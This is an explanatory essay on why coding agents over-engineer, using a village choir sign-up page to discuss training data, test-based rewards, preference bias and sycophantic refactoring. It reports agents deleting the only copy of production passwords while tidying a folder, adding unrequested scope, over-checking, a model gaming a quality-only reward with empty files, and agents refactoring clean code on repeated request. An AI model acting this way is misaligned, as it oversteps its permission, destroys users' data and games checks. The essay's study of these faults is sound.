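# Why coding agents over-engineer, and how to fit their work to a user's real project

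## What counts as over-engineering by a coding agent

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to read files, edit code and run commands until it treats the task as finished. Over-engineering means building more structure, generality or protection than a project's real use calls for. Programmers complained about it in each other's work long before agents existed, and now they complain about it in agents' work too. *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic's guide to writing instructions for its Claude models, warns that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tend to create extra files, add unnecessary abstractions and build in flexibility that nobody requested. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, which covers a later model, still offers a ready-made instruction against unrequested features and refactoring, for use at the higher effort settings.

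Someone in a village choir might ask an agent for a sign-up page. The choir has 40 members and one organiser, and it needs the page for one season. A suitable build would be one small web app with one database file and a password so that only the organiser can see who has signed up. The whole thing might be a couple of hundred lines of code.

An over-built version could split sign-ups, member records and emails into separate services, which are programs that run on their own and exchange messages over a network. Confirmation emails would wait in a job queue until another program picked them up. A cache would store copies of the member list to reduce load on the database, which might otherwise get a dozen requests a day. A role system would distinguish administrators, editors and viewers, although the choir has only one organiser. A plug-in layer would let future developers add new kinds of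 sign-up without changing the core code, even though nobody will run the program after the season ends.

Both versions pass the obvious test of whether a singer who fills in the form is added to the list. But the second choir's organiser has to keep several programs running instead of one. If the program that empties the queue stops, the page keeps accepting names but no confirmations go out.

### How an agent comes to write code

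A coding agent is built on a model that continues text. In *How coding agents work*, the programmer Simon Willison reduces the rest to a system prompt and some tools in a loop, which is nearly enough detail here. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, including code, from which it learns what usually follows what. One result is a training prior, meaning the defaults the model applies to a project in the absence of other instructions. Developers then adjust its behaviour through post-training, using worked examples, human preferences between answers, or automatic rewards, such as a reward for code that passes a set of tests.

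The harness is the software around the model that supplies the instructions, the tools and the loop. Its system prompt, which users normally do not see, can run to hundreds of lines, and many projects add a context file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, with standing instructions that the agent reads when it starts work. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) points out that the user's request is only a small part of what the model receives. The system prompt and context file directly shape the code. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, used to have an instruction to write no comments by default. For newer models, Anthropic replaced it with an instruction to match the comment density, naming and idiom of the surrounding code.

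Suppose the organiser types one sentence asking for a sign-up page for the choir. The harness adds its own instructions and any context file, then sends everything to the model. The model replies with a tool call, perhaps to list the files in the folder. The harness runs the command, appends the result and sends the whole conversation back, because the model keeps no memory between calls. This repeats until the page exists. If the folder was empty, the conversation contains no mention of 40 people or one season. The model still has to choose a database and a layout, so it picks whatever its training made likely.

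That exchange leaves out the project context, which is who will use and maintain the program, what data it handles, how long it will be used, how much money is at stake, and the budget. The project's stated scale is whatever the user has said about its size and stakes. An organiser who types only the bare request, without mentioning the 40 members or the single season, has not stated the scale.

### Neighbouring faults

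Several other terms appear alongside "over-engineering", often as synonyms. One is "gold-plating", which comes from requirements engineering, the study of how builders find out what their customers need.

| Term | Meaning | On the choir page |
|---|---|---|
| Over-engineering | Building more structure, generality or protection than the project's real use calls for | `class StorageBackend(ABC)`: a layer for swapping databases, with one database behind it |
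| Over-editing | Changing more existing code than a requested fix or feature requires | The fix is `count > 40` to `count >= 40`; the agent rewrites the whole sign-up function |
| Scope creep | Doing things that nobody requested, whether or not they are well built | `@app.post("/newsletter")`: a mailing list next to the form |
| Gold-plating | Adding features or refinements that the customer did not ask for and does not need | `export_pdf(theme="baroque")`: the member list in a choice of decorated layouts |
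| Under-building | Leaving out something the project does need | `@app.get("/members")` with no password check: anyone can read the singers' phone numbers |

Over-editing is the easiest kind to define, because a bug can have a known smallest fix. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted small bugs in correct Python functions, so the smallest fix was to remove the bug. They counted any working fix that changed more than that as over-editing. In one case, changing a single line was enough, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, including input checks, type conversions and code to resample a curve. Both fixes passed the same five tests. Zhu and colleagues exclude new programs and deliberate redesigns, which seems right because on the choir's first day there is no existing code to over-edit.

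Scope creep often starts from a reasonable worry. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a case in which a reviewer and a critic question the main agent's plan. The task was to add one argument, `header_rows`, to a table writer in the astronomy library Astropy. The reviewer asked what would happen if a user called `read()` separately, and the critic did not reject the question as out of scope. So the agent added a `read()` method, removed a class variable, and failed the hidden tests. A 24-line patch produced without the reviewer and critic stuck to the request and passed those tests. Agents also overstep when handling files. In an example from *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), someone casually asks four agents to tidy a folder of five files, and three of the agents delete the only copy of a set of production passwords and keys.

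Gold-plating is narrower than scope creep because it involves a judgement about need. The organiser's password shows why that judgement matters. Nobody asked for a password, so adding one is literally scope creep, but an agent that left it off would put 40 people's details on a public page. Whether a feature is excessive therefore doesn't depend only on whether the user requested it.

The word "over-engineered" is also used in different senses. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the reasons why agents write longer fixes than people do, and uses the word only for surplus architecture, meaning new classes, wrappers and options for flexibility that nobody needs. It lists defensive code, scope creep, heavy documentation and wordiness separately. Anthropic's sample instruction against over-engineering covers scope, documentation, defensive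 code and abstractions together. The wider sense is more useful for judging whether a build fits its project, since a pointless fallback burdens the user just as much as a pointless class.

Length is also a poor measure of over-engineering. Researchers usually compare an agent's patch, the set of changes it makes to a codebase for one task, with the developer patch, the change human maintainers made for the same task. Many of the tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 Python problems from real repositories. Agents' patches are longer than developers', but Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) object in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* that the extra lines may be tests, which a reviewer might want. They instead undo one block of the patch at a time and rerun the task's tests. If a test then fails, the block was necessary.

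This is a much better definition than line count, but it makes need depend on the tests. Goel and colleagues treat the share of unneeded blocks as an upper bound on true excess, because tests miss some behaviour that matters. In the choir example, tests could instead hide excess. If someone had written tests for the over-built page, removing the job queue would break them, so the queue would count as needed regardless of how many people sing in the choir.

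### Excess is relative to the project

If a bank's program sends a payment to another bank and the connection drops, it is ordinary good practice for the code to try again, wait longer between attempts and attach an identifier so that the money cannot move twice. The same retry logic, written equally well, could be used for a choir's confirmation email, but there it guards against a singer missing the email, and the organiser will see that singer at the next rehearsal anyway.

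Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ParanoiaEval*, turned this dependence into a benchmark. It consists of 200 pairs of coding tasks, and the two tasks in a pair are the same except for one fact. With the fact present, some precaution is unnecessary; with the fact missing or reversed, that evidence no longer rules the precaution out. A fact can do this in four ways:

- The failure cannot happen, or does not matter, for example because the program can regenerate the data that a backup would protect.
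- Someone else already deals with it, such as an automated system that runs the full test suite on every change.
- The user has set a limit, say on how many times to repeat a check.
- The user has decided to accept the risk.

Luo and colleagues state each fact as a fact ("this is the final version") and never as an order, so the agent has to draw the conclusion itself. They formally define a precaution as unnecessary if it lies outside the smallest set of actions that completes the task and guards against a nameable failure more than the evidence warrants. The second condition makes the definition depend on project context, so the verdict on the same action changes across the pair.

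Luo and colleagues designed their benchmark so that an agent would come across the deciding fact during the task. In a real project, that fact may not be written down. The choir's organiser, for example, may never have written "one season" anywhere.

Programmers already had a rule against over-engineering for future needs, known as YAGNI ("You aren't gonna need it"). It comes from Extreme Programming, a method that opposed the heavy up-front planning of the late 1990s. Fowler (2015), in *Yagni*, traces the phrase to Chrysler's C3 project, where Chet Hendrickson kept bringing Kent Beck capabilities that the system would soon need and Beck gave the same answer each time. The early write-up, on the C2 wiki's *You Arent Gonna Need It* page, tells programmers to build things when they need them, not when they foresee needing them. Fowler lists four drawbacks of building early: the work itself,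 the delay to something more useful, the added complexity that makes later changes harder, and the repairs needed when the guess was broadly right but wrong in detail. The rule assumes that code is easy to change, so Fowler exempts refactoring and automated tests from it. It also doesn't excuse skimping on the current task. Beck wrote on the wiki that YAGNI is "not the same as forgetting experience, acting stupid, or abandoning morals". The rule allows the choir's password, which is needed on the first day, but not the plug-in layer, which a program used for one season is unlikely to need.

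### Three explanations and a defence

People who work with agents give three explanations for why one might build the large version for a small choir.

The first explanation is that agents copy the typical codebase in their training text. On this view, the code that models learn from comes disproportionately from projects bigger and longer-lived than a choir page, and agents reproduce the queues and role systems those projects use. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which Claude often responds to a vague request by falling back on industry best practices that may not fit the task.

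Another explanation is that post-training and the harness encourage over-engineering. If a reward depends on passing tests and doesn't penalize extra code, a fallback that might catch a failure is always worth adding. Harness instructions to be thorough have the same effect. Wang and colleagues describe a research field that keeps producing harder tasks with automatic checks and training agents to finish them alone, which is consistent with this explanation but far from proof of it.

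The agent may also not know enough about the project. Human builders, too, add things nobody asked for when they lack context. Anthropic advises users to think of Claude as a brilliant new employee who does not know their norms and workflows. Wang and colleagues describe a spiral in which the model starts building without inferring the unstated constraints, the user rejects the result and explains further, and new misunderstandings appear.

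The defence is that much of the extra code is worth having. Tests and error handling catch failures that the user never thought about, and a missing password does more harm than an unneeded class. Willison, in *Writing code is cheap now*, also observes that many engineering habits developed because code was expensive to produce, and that this cost has now collapsed. Beck, in *The Cost YAGNI Was Never About*, replies that YAGNI still applies when code is cheap. The argument, which Beck had a language model write out, is that the rule was always about committing to a structure before knowing what it has to do, and that this costs as much as ever.

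The explanations are compatible, and two of them are closely linked, because habits from training matter most where context is missing. But they lead to different predictions. If agents only lack context, they should stop over-building the page once the organiser types "40 members, one season". If the habit comes from training, some of it should remain after that message, and perhaps even after a blunt instruction to keep things small. Separating the effects of training text and training rewards is harder, and would take something like comparing the same model before and after post-training. If the defence is right, somebody should miss something when the extra code is removed.

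So it matters how much of the added code is unneeded, whether agents hold back when told to, and how much they can work out from the files and the wording of a request. When an agent can't work out what the user needs, it could ask. Requirements engineers call this elicitation, which means finding out what stakeholders need by interview, observation or other means. Whether a question justifies the interruption depends on the value of information, which is how much the expected loss from a decision falls if the agent learns a fact before deciding. Asking the choir's organiser how many people will use the page, and for how long, takes a few seconds of their time, and the answer removes any reason to build the queue, the cache and the plug-in layer.

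## First explanation: agents copy the typical codebase they were trained on

When the choir's organiser gives the model a one-sentence request and an empty folder, the model has little information about how big the project should be. According to this explanation, it assumes the project is like those in its training text, most of which were bigger than a choir page.

A treasurer who writes 60 lines to chase late subscriptions has little reason to put them on GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code, while a team looking for contributors or customers has good reason to. Articles about software also favour larger systems, because few people write up how to sell 80 tickets for a concert in a village hall. Cervantes, Kazman and Cai (2025), in *An LLM-assisted approach to designing software architectures using ADD*, had a model design a ticketing system, then looked online for similar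 designs that the model might have read. Of the four they found, one described a system for a stadium, another described a scalable platform for an entertainment brand, and the only one with much technical depth explained how to design a site like Ticketmaster.

A long program also influences a model more than a short one, because the model learns from every line. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gathered 200 open-source programs, the largest of which has 2.7 million lines of code. About 13,500 choir pages of 200 lines each would take up as much of a dataset as that one program.

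### What the datasets contain

Companies that sell the leading models rarely disclose what they trained on, so the evidence comes from open datasets. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey, ranks The Stack as the most influential of these and its second version as the industry standard. To build that version, Lozhkov, Li and colleagues started with the latest copy of every GitHub repository in the Software Heritage archive, a non-profit collection of public code (*StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, 2024). They filtered source code mostly by properties of the files themselves, dropping machine-generated files, encoded data and anything over 100,000 lines, so a 200-line choir page would normally get in.

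Popularity had only a small effect on which data was included. Where several files were nearly identical, Lozhkov and colleagues kept the one from the repository with more stars, which users give to projects they like, and more forks, which are copies that other users make. They also added documentation for the most popular libraries, manuals for systems such as the Linux kernel, and 3,541 free programming books. But they gave popular projects less weight by including millions of notebooks, which mix code with notes and are often one person's one-off analysis, and by keeping only about 100 pull requests (proposed changes) from any project that had more than 1,000.

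A licence rule may have excluded more small projects than any rule about stars. *The Stack* (2022), which documents the first version of the dataset, admitted only files with permissive licences, and its licence detector found no licence in more than 80% of repositories. Someone who uploads a weekend project may well not add one. The second version accepts unlicensed files.

Some datasets filter by popularity. *An Empirical Study on the Usage of Transformer Models for Code Completion* (2021) required each project to have 100 commits (saved changes), 10 contributors and 10 stars, expressly to exclude toy and personal projects. *CCT5* (2023) took code changes only from projects with more than 500 stars. Both papers trained small research models, but *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on a much larger open model, also takes pull requests, issues and commits only from repositories with over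 10 stars.

A ten-star filter would miss about nine in ten of the projects that people now use agents on. *BOXBOX* (2026) found 118,517 repositories with coding-agent activity between May and August 2026 and kept the 103,475 whose details and code could be retrieved. Of those, 93,992 had fewer than 10 stars. Filters that also check for developer activity can exclude an even larger share of personal projects. *An Empirical Study of Dotfiles Repositories Containing User-Specific Configuration Files* (2025) collected 147,548 repositories in which people keep their own computer settings, then required five stars and signs of an active developer, which left 3,305.

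A newer kind of filter selects repositories for their structure. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes a recipe for extra training before post-training. The recipe keeps a repository only if at least 20% of its code files import another file from the same repository, which would exclude the choir page because it is a single file. It also drops very large repositories, those above two million tokens (word fragments).

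Filtering the bulk of the code by stars may also make the model worse. *SantaCoder* (2023) trained the same small model on differently filtered data. The star filter removed over 60% of the text, and scores on a test of filling in missing code fell by 5–11%, although the smaller dataset may itself explain the drop. *OpenCoder* (2024) instead cleans its files with more than 130 language-specific rules.

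So the popularity argument holds for parts of the data, especially the records of how people change code, but is weak for most of it. Most public repositories aren't large systems. *What's in a GitHub Star?* (2018) points out that most GitHub repositories are forks with very little activity. Banks don't publish their payment systems, so public code also lacks much of the real "enterprise" software. The argument from volume is stronger because it requires only a minority of projects to be big.

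### The choir example as arithmetic

Suppose the training prior does lean towards large projects. We can use Bayes' rule to see how much of the over-engineering that would explain. The numbers here are illustrative.

Before the organiser mentions scale, the model gives a 20% chance that the project is small, 30% that it is medium and 50% that it is large. The organiser then adds "40 members". The chance of someone writing that is 60% if their project is small, 5% if it is medium and 0.1% if it is large. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting chance by the chance of those words for that project size, then rescales the results so they add up to 100%.

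| Project | Prior | Chance of "40 members" | Prior × chance | Full updating | Weak updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20% | 0.6 | 0.12 | 89% | 38% |
| Medium | 30% | 0.05 | 0.015 | 11% | 35% |
| Large | 50% | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.4% | 27% |

The last column repeats the calculation for a model that underweights the words, by raising each chance to the power 0.2. This changes 0.6, 0.05 and 0.001 to about 0.90, 0.55 and 0.25, so the ratios between them shrink. A power of 1 would give the words full weight, and a power of 0 would give them none.

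The effect is easier to see in the odds of a small project against a large one, which start at 0.4 to 1. The words are 600 times more likely to come from a small project than from a large one, so full updating moves the odds to 240 to 1. Under weak updating the factor is only about 3.6, and the odds reach 1.4 to 1. If an agent built for each size with a probability equal to its belief in that size, it would build too big in 62% of runs under weak updating, compared with 11% under full updating.

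If the organiser never mentions the 40 members, a skewed prior is enough to make the agent build the queue and the role system. But it can't alone explain why an agent that reads "40 members" still builds for a large organisation. Even with a prior of 1% small, 30% medium and 69% large, fully updating on the stated size would leave "large" at about 3%. "Medium" would be at 69%, so the choir might still get more than it needs. For the agent to disregard the stated size, something must also reduce its effect. "40 members" may have little effect among hundreds of lines of harness instructions, or training may reward thoroughness whatever the user has said.

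The training text could still be the cause in a way the arithmetic doesn't account for. A model could correctly conclude that the project is small and still build the large version, because small example apps often exist to demonstrate techniques for large systems. For example, a tutorial that uses a to-do list to teach job queues could lead a model to associate the two.

### What agents pick when nobody names a tool

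The best evidence on defaults comes from Amplifying, which sells benchmarking to makers of developer tools and so has a commercial interest in showing that agents' choices matter. Its study, *What Claude Code Actually Chooses* (Ong and Vikati, 2026), collected 2,430 responses from Claude Code in four starter projects: a subscription web service, a Python data service, a browser-based invoicing app and a command-line tool. The prompts covered 20 categories and named no products; a typical one was "i need a database, what should i use". The researchers used three Claude models, ran everything three times, and wiped the agent's changes after each prompt. Claude Code itself then read the responses and found a clear main choice in 2,073.

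Some tools got nearly all the picks in their category. GitHub Actions took 94% of the picks for automated builds and tests, Stripe 91% for payments, and shadcn/ui 90% for interface components. Every deployment pick for the JavaScript web projects was Vercel, the company behind the web framework Next.js. PostgreSQL, which runs as a separate server, took 58% of the database picks, and SQLite, which keeps everything in one file, took 16%. The choir needs SQLite, though none of the four starter projects was as small as a choir page.

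The agent also built its own solution in 252 picks, or 12%. Home-made solutions appeared in 12 of the 20 categories, though they led in only a few. They made up 69% of the picks for feature flags, which are switches that turn a feature on for some users. Ong and Vikati checked 50 of the home-made picks by hand and found that about 80% were built from scratch.

Avoiding an outside service doesn't guarantee a small build. Some of these builds were as light as plain CSS or a cache in the program's own memory, but the feature flags came with percentage-based rollout, which uses hashing to decide who gets a feature, and some of the monitoring had its own alerting pipeline.

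The clearest shift towards smaller builds came with a newer model. Ong and Vikati found that for background work in Python, Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose Celery, a job-queue system, while Claude Opus 4.6 never did and most often used the simple background tasks built into the project's web framework. Only 61% of the background-job prompts produced a clear pick, so these figures rest on few cases. For caching in Python, Redis, a separate data store, fell from 93% of picks to 29%, and half of the newer model's picks were home-made. A queue and a cache are two of the things that made the second choir page too big.

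A follow-up study, *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (Ong, 2026), gave the same prompts to Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex across 12 categories and five projects. Home-made solutions made up 33% of Claude Code's picks and 28% of Codex's. When asked about search for a new web service, Claude Code recommended the search built into PostgreSQL because the project was at an early stage and would need a database anyway. Given the same prompt and project, Codex recommended Algolia, a paid search service. So Claude Code's answer, at least, took the project's size into account.

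### Whether training text explains the defaults

Ong, in *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack*, calls training data the biggest driver of agents' stack choices. Claude Code's system prompt names no frameworks and instructs the model to follow the project's existing patterns, which an empty folder doesn't have. Ong also notes that rewording a request left the pick unchanged about 76% of the time. But any fixed habit would survive rewording, including one from post-training, and the unchanged project files could also explain the consistency.

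The shift from Celery to built-in tasks has two competing explanations, both from the same company. Ong and Vikati assume that the three Claude models share one base training corpus and attribute their differences mainly to post-training. Ong's essay attributes the same differences to newer training text. Outsiders can't determine which explanation is right without access to the training data.

The agent also rejected tools that are common in old repositories, which fits poorly with plain copying of the most common code. It never made Redux, long a standard way to manage data in web apps, its primary pick, although it mentioned Redux 23 times. Express, a widely used web server library, was never its primary pick either. Perhaps recent text influences the agent more, or post-training favours newer tools.

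Company ownership also complicates this explanation. In Ong's comparison, Codex picked Statsig, which OpenAI owns, in 27% of feature-flag responses, and Claude Code never picked it. Claude Code picked Bun, which Anthropic owns, for 63% of the questions about running JavaScript, compared with 13% for Codex. Both companies can train on the same public web, so I would expect closer agreement if public text alone determined the agents' choices, though the companies may mix that text differently. The product around the model can also matter. When Amplifying (2026) gave OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse the same app prompt, Dots published through OpenAI's ChatGPT Sites, while Muse built local apps.

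### Architectures that models propose

Models' work looks more "enterprise" when people ask for a whole design. Cervantes and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025, the requirements for the ticketing system and a step-by-step design method. Late in the process, the model proposed a service mesh, a layer of helper programs that manages traffic between services. When the researchers questioned the complexity, the model agreed that an improved API gateway, a single entrance for requests, would achieve the same result, and changed the design.

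The design also included separate recovery managers for payments, tickets and deliveries. Two professional architects reviewed it and rejected the recovery plan, because the system as a whole should handle recovery from a regional outage. Each recovery manager looks like a standard pattern that the model applied without checking whether it belonged there.

This evidence about the training prior is heavily confounded, though. The instructions told the model to act as a senior architect in "Enterprise Systems" with microservices among its skills, and the requirements included many people buying tickets at once. Cervantes and colleagues also asked for three designs of a hotel pricing system without the step-by-step method, and all three used microservices. The requirements for that system called for a cloud-native approach and gave scalability high priority, so a human architect might also have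 chosen microservices.

In *Towards a Characterization of Microservice Architectures Generated by Large Language Models*, Pereira, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI and DeepSeek models to split two existing systems into microservices. The models produced fewer, larger services when the prompt had no worked examples than when it did. Including examples affected the results more than whether the model came from OpenAI or DeepSeek. Because the prompts asked for microservices, the study can't show whether the models would use them without being told to, but it does suggest that these models don't split systems to an extreme by default.

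### Large files and few functions

The strongest evidence against the copying explanation comes from Yang and colleagues. They gave nine models a working program and its documentation, then asked them to rebuild it in any language and layout, without the source code or internet access. The originals included SQLite and FFmpeg, whose public code is almost certainly in the training text. If the models were copying the typical codebase, they should have produced many small files in nested folders.

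The models did the reverse. Among the 207 rebuilds that passed at least 75% of the tests, the median had 1,173 lines and 3 files, compared with 3,068 lines and 15 files in the original. Two-thirds had shallower folder nesting than the original, and only 2% had deeper nesting. Rebuilds by the four models that the researchers examined more closely had 10–29% as many functions as the originals, and the functions were longer.

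Some of this gap has ordinary causes. A rebuild that fails a quarter of the tests may lack features, and the originals had a median of 22 contributors, who can work more easily in separate files. Most of the programs also run on one machine from the command line, so there is little opportunity to add unnecessary services. And 15% of the rebuilds were longer than the originals, typically on the smaller tasks, and the choir page is a very small task.

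Newer models can show a related habit of concentrating a program's complexity in a few tangled functions. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026), which cites Yang and colleagues on large single-file programs, measures this concentration. It multiplies the number of independent paths through each function by the square root of the function's length, then calculates the share of the total that comes from functions with more than ten paths. Even with a general reminder to keep code maintainable, that share was 70% for GPT-6 Luna and 5% for Claude Haiku 5.5 in a benchmark where agents extend their own programs. When the harness also identified the functions that were too complex, Luna's share fell to almost zero. *Can AI Agents Generate Microservices?* (2026) notes that some studies find model-written code more complex than human code, while others find it simple.

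A program can be both badly organised and over-built. For example, one long file could hold the choir's sign-up form, a queue, a cache and three user roles. But these findings do rule out the idea that agents reproduce the whole style of a large professional codebase.

"Popular default" therefore describes the agents' tool choices better than "enterprise default", if "popular" means recently popular among web developers. Most of this evidence fits "enterprise default" poorly. Agents that favoured enterprise tools would be expected to choose Amazon, Google or Microsoft hosting, but Ong and Vikati found no primary deployment picks for any of them. An organiser who accepted the agents' defaults would probably get a fashionable web framework, a PostgreSQL server and a hosting account. That is more than 40 singers need, but far less than the version with separate services and a plug-in layer.

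### Isolating the effect of the data

The most direct test would compare the same model before and after post-training. Some developers release both versions. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* puts each repository's README, the introductory file, before its code, so a researcher could give a model trained this way a README for the choir page and have it write the code that follows. If that code already contained queues and roles, the habit would come from the training text, but if they appeared only after post-training, the text would be an unlikely cause.

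This comparison can mislead because post-training can also sharpen an existing tendency, turning an option the earlier model chose half the time into one the later model chooses nearly every time. Researchers would therefore have to compare how often each feature appears across many runs. They would also need to run the test with and without "40 members", since the size of the change would show how much weight each version gives those words.

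Researchers could also adapt the *SantaCoder* experiment by training one small model on popular repositories and another on a random sample of the same total size, which would remove the doubt about the smaller dataset. They would then put both models through identical post-training and ask each for the choir page. *SantaCoder*'s tests scored whether the code worked but didn't measure how much code the models wrote.

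An easier test is to change the language of the request. In a study of Kimi, GLM and Claude models, Amplifying reports that the models made different choices when asked the same tool questions in English and Chinese in the same repositories. The project's needs don't change with the language, but the text that a model associates with the request does. This supports the idea that training data influences these choices, but it doesn't show which stage of training is responsible, because post-training examples may also differ between languages.

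## Second explanation: training rewards and agent set-ups favour doing more

According to the second explanation, agents learn to build too much during post-training, or at least never learn to stop, and the harness can make the problem worse.

### What a pass-or-fail reward pays for

When the reward comes from tests, the model attempts each task several times. After each attempt, a program runs tests that the model hasn't seen and turns the result into a reward. The training algorithm then makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a minimal reward function in Python that returns 1.0 if the tests pass and 0.0 if they fail or take more than three seconds. The length of the code doesn't affect the reward, and asking the user a question wouldn't add to it.

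Suppose a developer used the choir page as a training task and made a pass worth 100 points. The model could submit any of the versions below, each of which includes everything in the one above it. The pass rates are invented. The last four columns show the expected reward, first with no penalty for code, then with three different penalties per line.

| Version | Lines | Pass rate | No charge | 0.01 per line | 0.1 per line | 0.5 per line |
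|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty file | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| Basic page | 200 | 80% | 80 | 78.0 | 60.0 | −20.0 |
| With a check for odd input | 205 | 83% | 83 | 81.0 | **62.5** | −19.5 |
| With retries for failed emails | 225 | 84% | **84** | **81.8** | 61.5 | −28.5 |
| With a layer for swapping databases | 285 | 84% | **84** | 81.2 | 55.5 | −58.5 |

An addition increases the reward when it raises the pass rate by more points than are deducted for its lines. With no deduction for length, the input check and the retries increase the reward, so training encourages them. The database layer leaves the reward unchanged, so training doesn't encourage it, but wouldn't remove the habit of adding one if the model had learned it from the training text.

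With any penalty per line of code, adding the database layer lowers the total reward. The retries add one point and take 20 lines, so they lower the reward once the penalty exceeds 0.05 points per line. Above about 0.4 points per line, submitting nothing earns the highest reward.

A penalty per line can also remove things the project needs. If no test tries to open the member list without logging in, the code for the organiser's password doesn't increase the reward, and the same small penalty that removes the database layer removes the password too. The developer would have to know which lines are unneeded and penalise only those. That depends on the project, since a bank may need the retries that a choir doesn't.

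*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies on improving model-written code, describes one group that rewarded a model for code quality alone. The model learned to hand in comments or empty files. The training methods in the review that avoided this also rewarded correctness. Kadam then trained two of Google's Gemma 4 models with a reward for passing tests without triggering warnings from code-analysis tools. Their code had about a third fewer maintainability warnings per thousand lines than the best of four answers from the original models, but it was hardly any less complex.

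### Extra work that doesn't change the result

Only measurement can show whether additions in practice leave an agent's reward unchanged or raise it. *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this for extra checks, such as repeated test runs, but not for extra code. Once an agent has fixed a bug and passed the one test the user asked for, it can submit the fix, run the test again or run the whole test suite. All three lead to the same result, so they earn the same pass-or-fail reward. Luo and colleagues call such a point a silent fork.

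In the paper's training runs with a small model, attempts with unneeded checks passed 97.8% of the time and the rest passed 96.5% of the time. Four much stronger models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, passed at least 98.8% of the time with unneeded checks and always passed without them. The extra checks therefore had almost no effect on the reward, though they made runs roughly one and a half times as long.

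Luo and colleagues trained a model for 12 rounds, rewarding only attempts that passed and contained no unneeded checks, but it kept over-checking about as often as before. Their training algorithm compares a group of attempts at the same task and updates the model only when their rewards differ. On tasks that didn't say how much to check, every attempt got the same reward in 71% of the groups.

If an attempt passes through five silent forks and the agent holds back at each one half the time, only about 3% of attempts are free of excess. Even if every attempt passes its tests, a group of eight has only a 22% chance of containing one that earns the reward. Longer tasks contain more forks, which lowers that chance further.

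Training the model at the point where the excess began worked better. Luo and colleagues found the first unneeded check in a successful run, had the model generate other actions from the same point, and trained it to prefer one that did only what the task required. They also included examples in which the worse choice was to submit before running a required check, so that the model wouldn't simply learn to check less. On new repositories, the share of runs with excess fell from 70.3% to 58.9%, compared with 67.7% when they applied the same method at random points.

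These results show that a habit can persist through training even if the reward never favoured it. Extra code may be different because it stays in the patch, where it can make a test pass or fail, so its relation to the resolve rate needs separate evidence. Developers can also reward restraint in the code itself, as Zhu and colleagues did by rewarding smaller edits.

### What raters and model judges prefer

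Tests can't show whether an explanation is clear or a design is sensible, so developers also train on preferences. People or other models choose between two answers, a reward model learns to predict those choices, and developers train the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Length was an early problem with this method. Kadam quotes a 2023 finding by Singhal and colleagues that rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement from training on human feedback. The study didn't cover code quality and its models are now old, but according to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), preferred answers still skew long and training amplifies the skew.

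The same paper describes a similar effect when the reward comes from a checklist. In one case, 90.2% of the checklist's weight went to things an answer should contain, and answers that met those criteria tended to be longer. A checklist for the choir page could easily favour additions too, because "handles a failed email" is a more natural item to write down than "has no job queue".

Some newer reward models have the opposite fault. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compares short and padded versions of correct maths answers. An older reward model favoured the padded versions, while some state-of-the-art models penalized them.

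Models that judge code don't consistently favour more either. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judge models against developers' choices between two AI outputs, using about 500 pairs each from chats, autocompletions and requested edits. It estimated how much weight developers and judges gave to qualities such as clarity and robustness. In chats, the judges liked longer explanations, while the developers liked shorter ones. With edits, the judges seemed to look for a correct and minimal change, while the developers put more weight on clear structure. The judges, none newer than GPT-5, also predicted developers' choices poorly, and even the best were only 6–18% above chance.

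There is less evidence about length bias in judging programs than in judging explanations. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) lists length bias among the known faults of model judges, but adds that almost no research had yet examined their biases in evaluating code.

A judge that prefers the simpler design when it is described in words might still reward the more elaborate program. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on pairs of solutions, first described in words and then written as code. The models often preferred one solution in words and the other in code.

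Preference training could plausibly encourage over-engineering, but nobody seems to have measured this directly. Kadam found no study that measured how length bias in training affects code quality.

### Ten requests to refactor clean code

Preference training may also make models too agreeable, or sycophantic. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) looked for sycophancy in refactoring, the practice of improving the structure of code without changing what it does. They started with Java code that needed little or no work, consisting of 50 short solutions to standard algorithm problems and 10 highly graded student projects. A model playing the user then asked an agent ten times in a row to refactor the code, never saying what to change or why. The agents were OpenAI's Codex with three GPT models and Claude Code with two Claude models, for a total of 3,000 turns.

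Jiang and colleagues expected a good agent to decline at once, or to tidy the code once and then stop. None of the five models did so reliably. The agents left the code alone in only 454 turns. On the algorithm problems, Claude Opus 4.8 first stopped at about turn three on average and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at about turn five, while the GPT models mostly kept going until around turn ten. Nearly all the improvement in measured quality came in the first turn. After that, the agents kept adding code and making classes more dependent on each other.

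Jiang and colleagues described this behaviour with six signals. The "elements" in the table are named parts of a program, such as classes and methods.

| Signal | What it measures | Result on the algorithm problems |
|---|---|---|
| Churn before stopping | Lines added, deleted or edited up to the first turn without an edit, divided by the original length | 8.2 (Sonnet 4.6) to 31.0 (GPT-5.4) |
| Churn after stopping | The same count for all later turns | 6.7 for Opus 4.8, the highest |
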